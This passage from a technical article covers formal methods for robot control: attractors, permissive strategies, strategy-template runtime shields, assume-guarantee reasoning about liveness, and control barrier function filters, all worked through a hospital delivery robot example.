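Y₀ = {goal}, Yᵢ₊₁ = Yᵢ ∪ CPre(Yᵢ).

The first round adds the start and the second adds the bay. When a round adds nothing, the resulting set is the **least fixed point**. *Solving Two-Player Games under Progress Assumptions* (Schmuck, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2023) calls this set the attractor, meaning the states from which a player can force a visit to the goal in finitely many steps. A state's **rank** is the round in which it enters the set, so the goal has rank 0, the start has rank 1 and the bay has rank 2.

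Both computations end with the same three states. Any move that stays in this set keeps the robot safe, but to reach the goal the robot also has to lower its rank. If every move lowers the rank, the robot arrives after at most as many moves as its initial rank, because the rank is a whole number and is zero at the goal. The move from the start to the bay raises the rank from 1 to 2, and the move back lowers it to 1 again. A planner that alternates between these two moves never reaches the goal, even though every second move lowers the rank.

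The direction of the computation matters because states can support one another in a circle. Suppose a wall blocks the way from the start to the goal. The set {start, bay, goal} still satisfies the equation Y = {goal} ∪ CPre(Y), because the robot can move from the start to the bay and from the bay to the start. The largest solution therefore includes the bay, which wrongly implies that the robot can reach the goal from there. The least fixed point excludes both the start and the bay, because it adds a state only if the robot can move from it to states already added, and each of these two would need the other to be added first. Circular support is valid for safety, because a robot that moves back and forth between the start and the bay forever never falls into the pit.

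Roy and colleagues use both computations for a simulated robot that has to reach a target area among three obstacles. Their first requirement is only the safety part of reach-avoid, so a robot that stands still outside the obstacles satisfies it. They compute every action compatible with this requirement, then solve the reachability problem using only these actions. Any choice among them is safe, so the second step cannot violate the safety requirement. But the second step produces a planner, a program that selects the robot's speed and turning rate all the way to the target. The proof for this planner does not cover other planners that choose among the same safe actions.

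### Why goal-reaching strategies do not add up

A filter leaves the planner a set of permitted moves at each step. In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) study strategies of this form and compare them by the behaviour they allow. A strategy wins if every run it allows meets the requirement.

Every safety game has a single most permissive winning strategy, which allows all the behaviour that any winning strategy allows. It allows a move if and only if the move leads to a winning position. No winning strategy can allow more, because the opponent can force a violation from any other position. The strategy needs no memory, since the current position determines which moves are allowed. Engineers can therefore build one filter that works for every planner and blocks a move only when safety requires it.

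There is no such strategy for the goal. On the hospital map, consider the strategies "visit the bay n times, then go to the goal" for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each of them reaches the goal. A filter that allowed all of them would have to allow another detour to the bay after any number of detours, because some of the strategies make one. The planner could then make detours forever, so the union of these strategies can fail to reach the goal.

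Bernet and colleagues prove that no most permissive winning strategy exists in any game that is not essentially a safety game. Suppose some infinite path stays among the winning positions and still loses. For each finite beginning of that path, some winning strategy follows that beginning and then switches to an ordinary winning strategy. A most permissive strategy would have to allow all these beginnings. But a strategy that allows every beginning of a path allows the whole path, so the most permissive strategy would allow the losing path and would not be winning.

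The smallest example has only two positions, and to win, the player must eventually stop visiting one of them. A player who moves back and forth between them forever loses, even though both are positions from which the player can win. In a slightly larger game, a winning strategy may allow a certain move as long as the run has passed through a bad position fewer than five times. Raising that limit to six would also work and would allow more, and the limit can always be raised again.

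The theorem allows exceptions. If every path through the winning positions reaches the goal, an ordinary filter that keeps the system among those positions delivers progress as well as safety. A parcel on a one-way conveyor belt is an example. *A Turn-Based Approach for Qualitative Time Concurrent Games* gives a linear-time method for computing the most permissive strategy in safety and reachability games, when one exists. For a mobile robot trying to reach a goal, there is usually no most permissive strategy, because the robot can brake and stand still, and standing still is a path that never reaches the goal.

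The argument about finite beginnings also applies to filters. A filter passes or refuses each request based on what has happened so far. If a trace violates the filter's rules, it does so at a particular request, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The traces a filter permits therefore form a safety property, whatever the engineers intended. "Eventually reach the goal" is not a safety property, so a filter that brings every planner to the goal must enforce a stronger property that is a safety property.

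On a finite map, a filter that guarantees every planner reaches the goal must also enforce a deadline. Suppose a filter permits runs that avoid the goal for any number of moves. There are only finitely many first moves, so at least one of them must begin arbitrarily long runs that avoid the goal. The same holds for the second move after that one, and for every later move. Choosing such a move each time produces an infinite run that the filter permits and that never reaches the goal. Therefore, if the filter permits no such infinite run, there is a number N such that every planner reaches the goal within N moves.

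This conclusion need not hold for a filter that makes random choices. Each time the robot is at the start, the filter could send it to the goal with probability one half, whatever the planner has requested. The probability of more than ten detours is then below one in a thousand, and the probability of endless alternation is zero, although no fixed number of moves is guaranteed to be enough. This filter still needs information about which move leads to the goal.

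### A filter with a deadline

The main objection to the claim that safety filters cannot deliver progress is that a deadline is a safety property, so engineers could give one even to a filter that can enforce only safety properties. The mathematics supports this objection. Bernet and colleagues turn a large class of games with infinite requirements into safety games by adding counters for visits to bad positions and forbidding the counters to overflow. The new game can be exponentially larger than the original, but it has a most permissive strategy.

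For the hospital robot, one counter is enough. Suppose the robot may make four moves. The state is now the robot's position and the number k of moves left, and running out of moves before reaching the goal counts as a violation. The filter passes a request only if the rank of the next position is at most the number of moves left after the request. In the following run, the planner requests the bay whenever it can.

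| Moves left | Position | Rank | Requests the filter passes | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | start | 1 | goal, bay | The robot goes to the bay |
| 3 | bay | 2 | start | The robot returns |
| 2 | start | 1 | goal | The filter refuses the bay, and the robot goes to the goal |

At the last step, a second visit to the bay would leave the robot one move, but it needs two to reach the goal from there. So the filter permits one detour and then forces the move to the goal. With five moves it would permit two detours, and with n moves it permits (n − 1)/2, rounded down.

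This is the same method that keeps the robot off the wall. The invariant set is all pairs of position and counter where the rank is at most k. Every pair in the set that is not at the goal has a safe action, which is a move that lowers the rank by one while the counter also falls by one. The induction then needs no assumption about the planner. An adversary who has read the filter's source code can delay the robot by up to two moves.

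But to compute the ranks, the filter now needs the location of the goal and a map of every route to it, which is much more information than it needed to stop the robot short of a wall. Its safe action has also changed from braking, which depends only on the next metre or so of floor, to moving along the shortest route, which depends on corridors that the robot's sensors cannot yet detect.

The filter has also taken over the planner's decision, because at the start with two moves left it permits only one request. The planner may have had a good reason to request the bay. For example, its camera might show a patient's bed coming down the corridor, and the robot should let it pass. A filter whose map contains no beds would block the detour.

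"Eventually reach the goal" is the union of "within 1 move", "within 2 moves" and so on, so each deadline excludes some behaviour that the original requirement allowed. A later deadline excludes less, but engineers then have to decide how much delay is acceptable. A deadline of a thousand moves leaves the planner almost complete freedom, but it also lets a bad planner make 499 trips to the bay before the filter steps in.

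### Which layer can force the outcome

The deadline shows that the formal labels do not determine what a controller can guarantee. A more useful test is which layer can force the outcome, whatever the other layer does. On the hospital map, we can apply this test by treating the planner as the controller's opponent and computing the controller's winning region.

Suppose the controller may refuse only unsafe moves, and the planner chooses freely among the rest. The controller can then guarantee reaching the goal from a position only if every safe move from it leads to a position already in the set where this is guaranteed. The start has a safe move to the bay, so the bay would have to join the set before the start. But the bay's only move leads to the start, so the start would have to join first, and neither position ever joins the set. If the controller may also refuse safe moves, it can allow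 only the move to the goal from the start, and both positions join the set.

| What the controller may refuse | It can keep the robot out of the pit from | It can bring the robot to the goal from |
|---|---|---|
| Only unsafe moves | start, bay, goal | goal |
| Any move | start, bay, goal | start, bay, goal |

Which safe action the planner chooses can determine whether the system reaches the goal, but it has no effect on whether the system falls into the pit. This is the simplest case of the asymmetry between safety and progress. The asymmetry depends on engineers giving the lower layer brakes and distance sensors while leaving the map and the destination to the planner.

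The test also gives the right answer in other cases. The 60-second deadline for the dock is a safety property, but a controller with only brakes cannot force it. "Never touch a person" is also a safety property, but no controller can force it if people may run into the robot. "Eventually stand still" has the form of a liveness property, yet a controller with good brakes can force it on a level floor against any planner.

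Sometimes neither layer can force the outcome. Schmuck and colleagues describe a game in which one player can wait or make a request, and the other can grant the request or make the first player wait again. The first player wins if a request is granted. Each request puts that player one move from winning, but the other player can refuse forever. In the hospital, the same problem might arise at a locked ward where a porter has to open the door. Even if the planner and controller were merged into one program with a perfect map, the robot would still depend on the porter.

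The robot can win if the porter is fair, meaning that if requests arrive infinitely often, the porter grants them infinitely often. The robot then only has to keep asking. Fairness sets no deadline, since the porter may always wait for one more request. A filter with a deadline would be useless here, because the ward's door has no finite rank. The robot's success depends on an assumption about the porter, who is outside both layers, and that assumption is itself a liveness property. Engineers can make the same kind of assumption about the planner, and programs can compute suitable conditions.

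### Strategy templates

A fixed deadline is a crude way to force progress, because it allows complete freedom until the last moment and none afterwards. Recent work looks for filters that interfere more gradually, and it starts by describing the good strategies differently.

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, describe a large set of strategies by placing conditions on individual moves. A **strategy template** uses three kinds of condition:

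- The system must never make an **unsafe** move.
- It may make a **co-live** move only finitely often.
- A **live group** is a set of moves. If the system visits the places where these moves begin infinitely often, it must make at least one of the moves infinitely often.

The template for the hospital map needs one unsafe move, from the start to the pit, and one live group, containing only the move from the start to the goal. A strategy can make a million detours before going to the goal and still satisfy the template, but one that makes detours forever violates it, because it visits the start infinitely often without ever making the live move. So a template can describe infinitely many successful strategies while excluding the endless alternation.

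This does not contradict Bernet and colleagues, because their theorem concerns strategies that a filter could apply one step at a time. The live group is a condition on the whole infinite run. The planner can still satisfy it after any finite number of detours, so a filter triggered by violations would never intervene.

The program that computes live groups works outwards from the goal. In each round, it first collects the places from which every path leads to the current set. It then looks for places where the system can choose to enter the set, makes these entrances a live group, and enlarges the set. So the groups follow the same order as the ranks, except that places with no choice, such as the bay, need no group.

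Templates are easy to adapt. In the paper's example, the system must visit either of two places infinitely often from a third, and both moves belong to one live group. If one move becomes unavailable, the system can use the other without solving the game again. Engineers can also combine templates for several requirements, but the combined conditions may conflict, and the method is incomplete, so it can miss a solution that exists. In tests on 1,400 benchmark games, it still found every winning position.

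### Shields that push harder over time

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) turns these templates into a working filter, called strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields (STARs). The paper presents STARs as a move away from shields that enforce only safety, since they also enforce liveness on an already trained policy. The paper is the most direct reply to the claim that a filter cannot bring an arbitrary planner to its goal.

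The shield works on policies that assign a probability to each available action. It counts how many times the robot has visited the beginning of a live group since last making one of the group's moves. At each step, the shield changes the policy's probabilities.

1. It sets the weight of every unsafe action to zero.
2. It adds γ times the count to the weight of each live action, where γ is the **enforcement parameter**. For co-live actions it subtracts γ times the number of times the robot has already taken them.
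3. It rescales the weights so that they sum to one, removes every action whose share is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again.

Suppose that, ignoring the pit on the hospital map, a policy at the start chooses the bay with probability 0.99 and the goal with probability 0.01. Let γ be 0.5 and the threshold θ be 0.2. On the first visit to the start, the count is zero and the goal's probability is below the threshold, so the robot goes to the bay. On the second visit, the goal's weight is 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51 out of a total of 1.5, so its probability is 0.34. This rises to about 0.5 on the third visit and 0.78 on the eighth. On the ninth, the bay's probability is 0.99/5 = 0.198, which is below the threshold, so the shield removes the bay and the robot has to go to the goal.

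The robot therefore arrives within 17 moves, and it needs all 17 in fewer than one run in a thousand. With γ = 2, the shield would force the goal on the third visit, after at most four detour moves. Without the threshold, the probability of going to the bay would shrink on each visit but never reach zero, so no fixed number of moves would guarantee arrival.

The shield in this example imposes a deadline, as any filter with a guarantee on every run must, but it raises the pressure step by step. Anand and colleagues prove that the count can never exceed the larger of (1/θ − 1)/γ and 1. With γ = 0.5 and θ = 0.2, this gives the eight detours of the example. Engineers can also change γ while the robot is running. They might keep it low during normal work and raise it when the battery is nearly empty and the robot has to reach its charger.

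The guarantee covers any policy that gives every action some positive probability, and a small random perturbation turns any other policy into one of these. When the robot starts in the winning region, every run of the shielded policy meets the requirement if the template treats chance events as an adversary's choices. If the template treats them as chance, the shielded policy meets the requirement with probability one. The shield needs the goal to compute the template, and it needs the graph, which records every state, the actions available there and the states each action can lead to. It does not need the policy's inner workings, the rewards or the probabilities of chance events. A STAR therefore has the same information as the deadline filter, and the same power to overrule a planner's safe choices.

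Several theorems limit how much the shield changes the original policy. For runs of any fixed length, engineers can choose γ and θ small enough that the probability of each acceptable history falls by less than any chosen amount. If the policy was trained for long-run average reward, they can also make the loss of reward as small as they like, provided the whole graph lies in the winning region and the robot can reach every state from every other. Without the last condition, a single visit to the goal could cut the robot off from all later reward, for example if a door locked behind it.

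However, reducing interference can delay arrival. With γ = 0.001 and θ = 0.01, the bound on the count is 99,000, which would allow about 198,000 moves of detours on the hospital map. The guarantee also weakens with distance from the goal. The paper's proof groups states into layers by their distance from the goal, and the robot may fall back to an outer layer each time it fails to move inwards, so the bounds for the layers multiply. With four layers and a bound of eight per layer, the worst case is on the order of 8⁴, or about 4,000, visits to the outermost layer.

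### The FactoryBot tests

Anand and colleagues tested the shield on FactoryBot, a set of simulated grids with randomly placed walls. One region of each grid gives the robot rewards, and the robot must also repeatedly visit another region. They generated 383 grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. In 194 "close" grids, the distance between the two regions was 10% to 20% of the grid's side length, and in 189 "far" grids it was 70% to 90%.

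For each grid, they computed a policy that maximised average reward and ignored the required visits. They ran the policy for 100,000 steps from a random position and recorded the average reward and the number of visits to the required region. They compared STARs with a simple alternative that adds random moves to the policy. On a grid where every cell is reachable from every other, a robot that moves partly at random will visit every cell again and again with probability one, so it meets the formal requirement without a map, but the time between visits may be very long.

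At similar rewards, the robots with STARs visited the required region much more often. Random moves could not raise visits above a very low frequency, because they sent the robot everywhere and not only towards the region. STARs could reach high frequencies if the robot gave up some reward. Raising γ increased visits and reduced reward on both types of grid. The effect was stronger on the far grids, where each visit took the robot away from its rewards for longer. The paper reports these results as averaged curves.

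The tests show that knowledge of the graph lets a filter make progress much more efficiently than random movement does. They provide less evidence about how STARs compare with other shields, because software for the two closest methods was not accessible and the only competitor was a simple alternative written by the team. The tests also do not challenge the proof's main assumption, because the shield's graph is exactly right on a simulated grid.

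A shorter test used LunarLander, a standard simulation in which a program steers a spacecraft to the ground. The original policy landed safely but not necessarily on the landing pad, and the shield was meant to make it land there. Because the craft moves continuously, the team divided its states into a grid and computed the template on that grid. The paper includes recordings of the landings but no success rates.

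Dividing continuous motion into a grid causes more difficulty for progress than for safety. Anand and colleagues note that a simplified model should overestimate what can happen when the requirement is safety, and underestimate it when the requirement is liveness. Including an impossible collision in the model only makes the filter more cautious than necessary, but if the model includes a route that does not exist, the filter may direct the robot to take it.

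Suppose a fire door between the start and the goal is closed, but the shield's graph still shows the way as open. The count rises with each detour until the shield makes the robot try the door. The robot stays where it is, but the shield resets the count because it depends on which action the robot took, not on where the robot ended up. The live group's condition is now satisfied, and the planner can send the robot back to the bay. If the shield detects that the move is unavailable, it can mark the move as unsafe and look for another. This map has no other, so the start would then no longer be in the winning region.

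## When planner and controller each wait for the other

A robot can stand still forever even when its map is right, its filter blocks nothing and both of its layers meet their contracts. Suppose the hospital's planner confirms the route to the next waypoint once the controller reports arrival at the previous one. The controller drives once the planner has confirmed a route, and reports when the robot arrives. When a nurse switches on the robot in its bay with a parcel to deliver, the controller doesn't drive because it has no confirmed route, and the planner doesn't confirm a route because it has no arrival report.

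Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the problem. The controller drives and reports its arrival every time a test bench confirms a route, and the planner confirms a route every time a bench reports an arrival. Engineers who then compared the two contracts would find that each layer supplies exactly what the other assumes.

### The Composition Principle

Abadi and Lamport's Composition Principle sets three conditions for combining contracts: each component i guarantees Mᵢ whenever its surroundings satisfy Eᵢ, the Mᵢ together imply M, and every Eᵢ follows from the Mᵢ and an assumption E about the outside world. Under the principle, the whole system then guarantees M whenever E holds. Two small examples show when this circular reasoning is harmless.

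Two components are connected only to each other. Component 1 guarantees it never sends a 1, assuming it never receives a 2. Component 2 guarantees it never sends a 2, assuming it never receives a 1. The three conditions hold, and the principle correctly implies that neither number is ever sent.

The principle fails if "eventually" replaces "never" throughout. Component 1 then guarantees that it eventually sends a 1, assuming that it eventually receives a 2, and component 2 guarantees the reverse. The three conditions still hold, so the principle implies that both numbers are eventually sent. But suppose component 1 does nothing until it receives a 2 and then sends a 1, while component 2 does nothing until it receives a 1 and then sends a 2. Both components satisfy both versions of their contracts. When they are connected, each waits for the other and neither number is ever sent.

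The robot in its bay has the same structure as the "eventually" example, with route confirmations and arrival reports in place of numbers. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, writes that example as two one-line programs. The variables x and y both start at 0. One program waits until y = 1 and then sets x to 1, and the other waits until x = 1 and then sets y to 1.

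Logic alone does not separate the two examples, because "if Q then P" and "if P then Q" together imply only that P and Q both hold or both fail. The modern algebra of contracts gives the same result. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines the composition of several contracts as the strongest contract that a system is sure to satisfy when its components satisfy theirs. When each guarantee is written as an implication, the composed guarantee is the intersection of the implications, which for our two components again means that P and Q both hold or both fail. In the "never" example, something else must rule out the case where both fail.

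### Who breaks a guarantee first

Suppose a component does send a forbidden number. Then there is a first time this happens, say when component 1 sends a 1 at step 7. No 2 had arrived by then, so component 1's assumption still held, and sending the 1 violated its contract. The same argument applies if component 2 goes first, so two components that satisfy their contracts can never send a forbidden number.

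This argument has a loophole, because a contract is an implication about the whole trace. If component 1 sends a 1 at step 7 and a 2 arrives at step 9, component 1's assumption has failed, so the trace formally satisfies its contract. Abadi and Lamport close the loophole by asking which traces a real component could produce. What component 1 does at step 7 can't depend on whether a 2 arrives later. In some other run no 2 follows, and sending the 1 violates the contract. A component that satisfies its contract in every run therefore can't send the 1 first.

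In the "eventually" example, if both components stay silent forever, both break their guarantees, but neither does so at any particular step. Component 1 can still send its 1 after step 7, or after step 7 million. The argument depends on identifying which component breaks its guarantee first, so it cannot be used here.

The argument also depends on each guarantee belonging to one component. Suppose the planner and the controller both guarantee that the robot never enters the surgical wing, and each assumes the same thing. Each contract is then "if the robot never enters the wing, it never enters the wing", which a robot satisfies even if it drives into the wing. Abadi and Lamport therefore require that only a component's own steps can violate the safety part of its guarantee.

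This requirement helps interpret Abadi and Lamport's remark that a system that does nothing satisfies any safety property. The remark is right about safety properties that only the system's own steps can violate, such as never driving into a wall on a level floor. It is wrong about a 60-second deadline, which is formally a safety property, because a robot that never moves will miss the deadline as time passes. A robot without a battery satisfies every property of the first kind, and Abadi and Lamport conclude that specifications need liveness properties to rule out such trivial solutions.

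Deadlines also show that a definite moment of failure is not enough to make guarantees compose. Suppose component 1 guarantees a 1 by second 60, assuming a 2 by second 60, and component 2 guarantees the reverse. If both can react instantly and each waits for the other, both deadlines pass at the same moment. Every property in the two contracts is a safety property, but neither component fails first, so the composition still guarantees neither a 1 nor a 2.

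### Liveness guarantees that do compose

Liveness can compose, despite the "eventually" example. Abadi and Lamport's main theorem covers components whose guarantees include liveness, provided that all the assumptions about their surroundings are safety properties.

Let M̄ᵢ be the smallest safety property that contains Mᵢ. For two components, and under the ownership conditions just described, the theorem says that if

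E ∩ M̄₁ ∩ M̄₂ ⊆ E₁ ∩ E₂,

then the composed system guarantees M₁ ∩ M₂ whenever the outside world satisfies E. Only the safety parts of the guarantees may support the assumptions, but the conclusion contains the guarantees in full, including their liveness parts. This is why the theorem rejects the "eventually" example. Every finite beginning of a trace can still lead to a 1, so the smallest safety property that contains "eventually send a 1" is the set of all traces. It supports no assumption whatever.

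An engineer whose contract does assume progress can often rewrite it. Abadi and Lamport prove that a progress assumption can become a condition inside the guarantee, as long as surroundings that have met their safety assumption so far can always still meet the progress assumption. Component 1 then assumes nothing, and guarantees that *if* a 2 eventually arrives, it eventually sends a 1. With component 2 rewritten in the same way, the theorem applies, and it follows that either both numbers are sent or neither is, which correctly allows for the case where both components wait forever.

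The robot's two layers can have contracts of this kind. The controller assumes that the planner never withdraws a confirmed route, and guarantees that after every confirmation the robot eventually arrives and the controller reports the arrival. The planner assumes that the controller never reports an arrival that has not happened, and guarantees that it eventually follows every report with a new confirmation. Each assumption is a safety property that the other layer can satisfy on its own, so both guarantees hold for the complete robot. They also hold for the robot that spent the day in its bay, because the planner confirmed no routes and the controller reported no arrivals.

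The contracts don't require either layer to act first. If the planner also guarantees unconditionally that it will confirm one route after it is switched on, that confirmation leads to an arrival, which leads to another confirmation, and so on for every waypoint.

### McMillan's rule

Specifications of processor components normally assume that their surroundings make progress, although Abadi and Lamport thought such assumptions unusual. McMillan, in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999), gives the example of two execution units, A and B. Sometimes an instruction in A needs a result from B, and sometimes an instruction in B needs a result from A. To prove that A always eventually produces a result, one has to assume that B does, and vice versa. A fixed ranking of the units would not help, because which unit depends on the other changes with the program.

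McMillan's rule allows such circular arguments if they contain a delay. An engineer proving that p holds at time t may assume q only up to time t − 1, and the same limit applies to assuming p when proving q. If both proofs succeed, p and q hold at all times. Otherwise, there would be an earliest time t at which one of them failed. But both held up to t − 1, so the proofs show that both hold at t, which is a contradiction. At time 0 there is no earlier time, so each must be proved without assuming the other.

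With more than two properties, the engineer draws a graph with an arrow from each assumed property to the property it helps to prove. Some arrows may have no delay, meaning the proof uses the assumption at time t itself, but the rule requires every cycle in the graph to contain at least one arrow with a delay. The remaining proof obligations are formulas that a model checker can verify separately by examining every state the system can reach. Rushby checked the two-property version with a theorem prover and found the proof surprisingly short.

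The rule can prove liveness because the properties p and q can themselves be about the future. In the processor, p might be "an instruction that is waiting at time t eventually finishes". Nobody can ever observe a violation of this property. But if some instructions never finish, one of them must have entered the processor first, at a definite time. The induction runs over instructions' entry times, so it doesn't matter how long they take to finish.

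McMillan applied the rule to a processor design that executes instructions out of order, a technique called Tomasulo's algorithm. Each instruction waits in a slot until its operands, the values it works on, have arrived. Often these are the results of other instructions. The proof has two main lemmas:

- The operands of every waiting instruction eventually arrive. The proof assumes that the instructions producing them eventually finish.
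- Every waiting instruction eventually finishes. The proof assumes that its operands eventually arrive.

An instruction that produces an operand always enters the processor at least one time unit before the instruction that uses it. So the arrow from "finishes" to "operands arrive" has a delay, and the arrow back does not need one. The proof required the model checker to verify five subgoals, each with at most 20 state variables, and took 3.2 seconds of computing time on a 233 MHz Pentium II. It covers designs with any number of registers, slots and execution units because the tool reduced the cases to a few representative ones.

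Those 3.2 seconds don't include the human work of finding the lemmas and dividing them into cases, for which McMillan could follow an earlier proof that the same design computes correct results. The proof must also assume that the arbiters, the circuits that choose which instruction goes next, are fair, because an arbiter that always chose other instructions could keep one waiting forever, like the porter at the locked ward.

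### The robot, one leg at a time

For the delivery robot, time can be counted in legs, each leg being the drive from one waypoint to the next. The engineers want to prove two statements for every k:

- Cₖ: the planner eventually confirms leg k.
- Dₖ: the robot eventually completes leg k, and the controller reports it.

The controller needs the confirmation for the same leg, so the proof of Dₖ assumes Cₖ, with no delay. The planner needs the report from the previous leg, so the proof of Cₖ assumes Dₖ₋₁, with a delay of one leg. The circular reasoning is valid under the rule because it contains a delay.

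The proof then fails at C₁, which has to hold without any earlier leg, and this is where the robot got stuck in the morning. Engineers can fix the design by changing either layer. At start-up, the planner can confirm the first leg, or the controller can report that it has "arrived" at its current position.

A missing delay would be worse than a missing start. Suppose the planner needs to see the corridor beyond a corner before it confirms leg k, but the robot would have to drive the first metre of leg k to see it. Cₖ and Dₖ then depend on each other within the same leg. The rule correctly excludes this circular dependency, because the robot would stop at the first blind corner, perhaps after hours of normal work. Making the metre up to the corner a separate leg restores the delay.

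Rushby describes a real circular dependency of this kind in the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for networks of computers that share a clock. Keeping the clocks synchronised requires knowing which computers are currently in the group, which in turn requires synchronised clocks. But the clocks in round t depend only on the membership in round t − 1, which depends on the clocks in round t − 2, so each round depends only on earlier ones. Engineers can also avoid the robot's circular dependency by sending waypoints at fixed times, so that the planner doesn't wait for a report.

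The rule proves that the robot finishes every leg. If the planner alternates between the start and the waiting bay, the robot can finish every leg without ever delivering anything. The engineers therefore need a separate argument that the legs lead to the dock, such as a rank that falls with each leg. They also have to prove the step from Cₖ to Dₖ for the controller, which is false if the confirmed route leads through a closed fire door.

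### Dining philosophers

More than two components can wait for each other in a circle. In a classic problem by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left and wait for the other one, nobody ever eats. They can prevent this by numbering the forks and always picking up the lower-numbered one first. The philosopher holding the highest-numbered fork in use then either has both forks or needs one with a higher number, which must be free.

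Two recent benchmarks test language models on the dining philosophers problem. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), two versions of the small open model Qwen3-14B deadlocked in 87% to 90% of episodes with five philosophers, while four closed models and Mistral-Small 24B stayed below 54%. Some episodes earned a high reward even though no philosopher ate.

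*DPBench* (2026) found that the deadlock rate fell to 0% when prompts told the models to take the forks in a fixed order or broke the symmetry between the philosophers in another way. When the philosophers acted one at a time, four of six agents avoided deadlock completely, although the confidence interval for that result extends to 16.1%, which is consistent with about 20 runs without a deadlock. The philosophers are equals, not a planner above a controller, and none of them comes with a proof. Still, the results suggest that components able to follow a good protocol will not reliably invent one when they all act at once.

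### Working systems that the rules cannot prove

McMillan's rule is sound because it never proves a property that the system violates, but it also fails to prove some properties that hold. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2000) gives an example with two jugglers who pass four tokens in a circle. At every step, each left hand receives whatever the other juggler's right hand was holding, and each right hand receives whatever the same juggler's left hand was holding. All four hands start full, so they stay full. Yet the rule cannot prove that both left hands are always full using only those two properties, because each left hand's next token comes from a right hand, and neither property covers the right hands. The proof succeeds once the engineer adds the property that the right hands are always full too.

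Maier proved in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (2003) that no cleverer rule can do without such help. A rule is complete in his sense if it applies whenever the components meet their separate obligations and the conclusion is true. It is compositional if an engineer can check its conditions on each component separately. A circular rule can be sound and compositional, but then it will miss some systems that work.

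The proof is a counting argument that extends to a hospital with many doors. Suppose a planner of type i works well, except that it may wait forever at door i for the controller to act. Likewise, a controller of type j may wait forever at door j for the planner. If only one layer waits, the other gets the robot moving again, so the robot can get stuck only if i = j. The obligations of a circular rule do not distinguish i = j from i ≠ j, because each layer may assume that the other delivers progress.

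So the rule has to check more properties of each layer. Suppose it checks three yes-or-no properties. These have only eight possible combinations, so among nine types of controller at least two, say types 4 and 7, must have the same combination. To be complete, the rule must accept a type 4 planner with a type 7 controller, because that pair works. To be sound, it must reject a type 4 planner with a type 4 controller. It can't do both, because the properties it checks are the same in both cases. If the rule checks more properties, the same problem arises in a hospital with more doors. Checking whether both layers wait at the same door would settle the matter, but a compositional rule must check each layer separately.

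So a designer can't take a failed proof as evidence of a deadlock. The handshake may be faulty, like the one at the blind corner, or it may work for a reason that checking the layers separately can't reveal. The designer can change the handshake until the rule applies, or examine the two layers together. Compositional rules are meant to avoid joint examination, since two layers with a thousand states each can have a million joint states. Maier thinks incomplete rules suit automatic tools well for this reason, and that people who write proofs mostly by hand might prefer a complete rule that isn't compositional.

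Another option is to add promises, as with the jugglers' right hands. Namjoshi and Trefler's paper contains a circular rule that is sound and also complete in a weaker sense, which Maier's theorem permits. If the system works, there are additional promises that make the proof succeed, but the engineer has to find them. These promises need only describe what passes between the components. Namjoshi and Trefler's *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010) also shows how to convert any proof by this rule into a non-circular one, and vice versa.

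For the robot, such a promise might be that the planner's record of the robot's position is accurate to within ten centimetres at each confirmation. Neither Cₖ nor Dₖ includes positions, but the controller can only drive a route that begins where the robot is. The proof that additional promises always exist uses a complete description of what each component can do at the interface as that component's promise. An engineer could write that description in an afternoon for a planner that sends one waypoint at a time from a fixed list. Probably nobody could write one for a neural network, so the engineer would have to look for a weaker promise that the network can be made to satisfy.

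## Safety filters that stop the robot short of its goal

A robot can also stop forever when neither layer is waiting for the other. The planner keeps requesting motion towards the goal, and the controller replaces each request with the closest safe motion, which in some places is to stand still. For filters that use control barrier functions, engineers can calculate where these places are and whether a small push would free the robot.

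### The barrier condition

Let s be the robot's state and u the input to its motors. Most of the theory covers **control-affine** systems, which obey

ṡ = f(s) + g(s)u.

Here ṡ is the rate at which the state changes, f(s) is that rate with no input, and the matrix g(s) gives the effect of the input.

A **control barrier function** h gives every state a number, which is at least zero for safe states and negative for all others. For every safe state there must be an input u that satisfies the barrier condition

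∇h(s)·(f(s) + g(s)u) + α(h(s)) ≥ 0.

The gradient ∇h(s) points in the direction in which h grows fastest, so the first term is the rate of change of h. The engineer chooses α, an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition allows h to fall no faster than α(h), which shrinks to zero at the boundary of the safe set, so the set is invariant.

Let k(s) be the requested input. The filter solves a **quadratic program**, which minimises a quadratic expression under linear constraints:

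minimise |u − k(s)|² over all u that satisfy the barrier condition.

When the robot's input is its velocity and the requested velocity violates the condition, the filter adds just enough velocity in the direction of ∇h to satisfy the condition. The goal's location affects the result only through the requested velocity.

### A round obstacle

Suppose the robot's input is its velocity, so f is zero and ṡ = u. Its position is (x, y) in metres and its goal is at (0, 0). The planner always requests the velocity (−x, −y), which points straight at the goal. A round obstacle of radius 1 has its centre at (0, 2). Let

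h = x² + (y − 2)² − 1 and α(h) = h, so that ∇h = (2x, 2(y − 2)).

The robot starts at (0, 5), directly above the obstacle, where the planner requests 5 m/s downwards. Here h is 8 and ∇h is (0, 6), so the vertical velocity must satisfy 6u_y + 8 ≥ 0. The filter slows the descent to 1.33 m/s. At (0, 4) the same calculation gives 0.75 m/s.

At (0, 3), the top of the obstacle, h is 0 and ∇h is (0, 2), so the condition is 2u_y ≥ 0. The request is (0, −3), and the closest permitted velocity is (0, 0), so the filter cancels the whole request. The robot could safely move sideways, but every sideways velocity is further from the request than zero is. The robot never quite reaches this point, because h falls as 8e^(−t), but it is within a centimetre after six seconds.

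The point (0, 3) is an **equilibrium**, a state that the system never leaves once it is there. To find out whether a push would free the robot, put it on the obstacle's surface at an angle θ from the top, at (sin θ, 2 + cos θ). The filter removes the part of the request that points into the obstacle and keeps the part along the surface, which is 2 sin θ. Since the radius is 1,

θ̇ = 2 sin θ, or about 2θ when θ is small.

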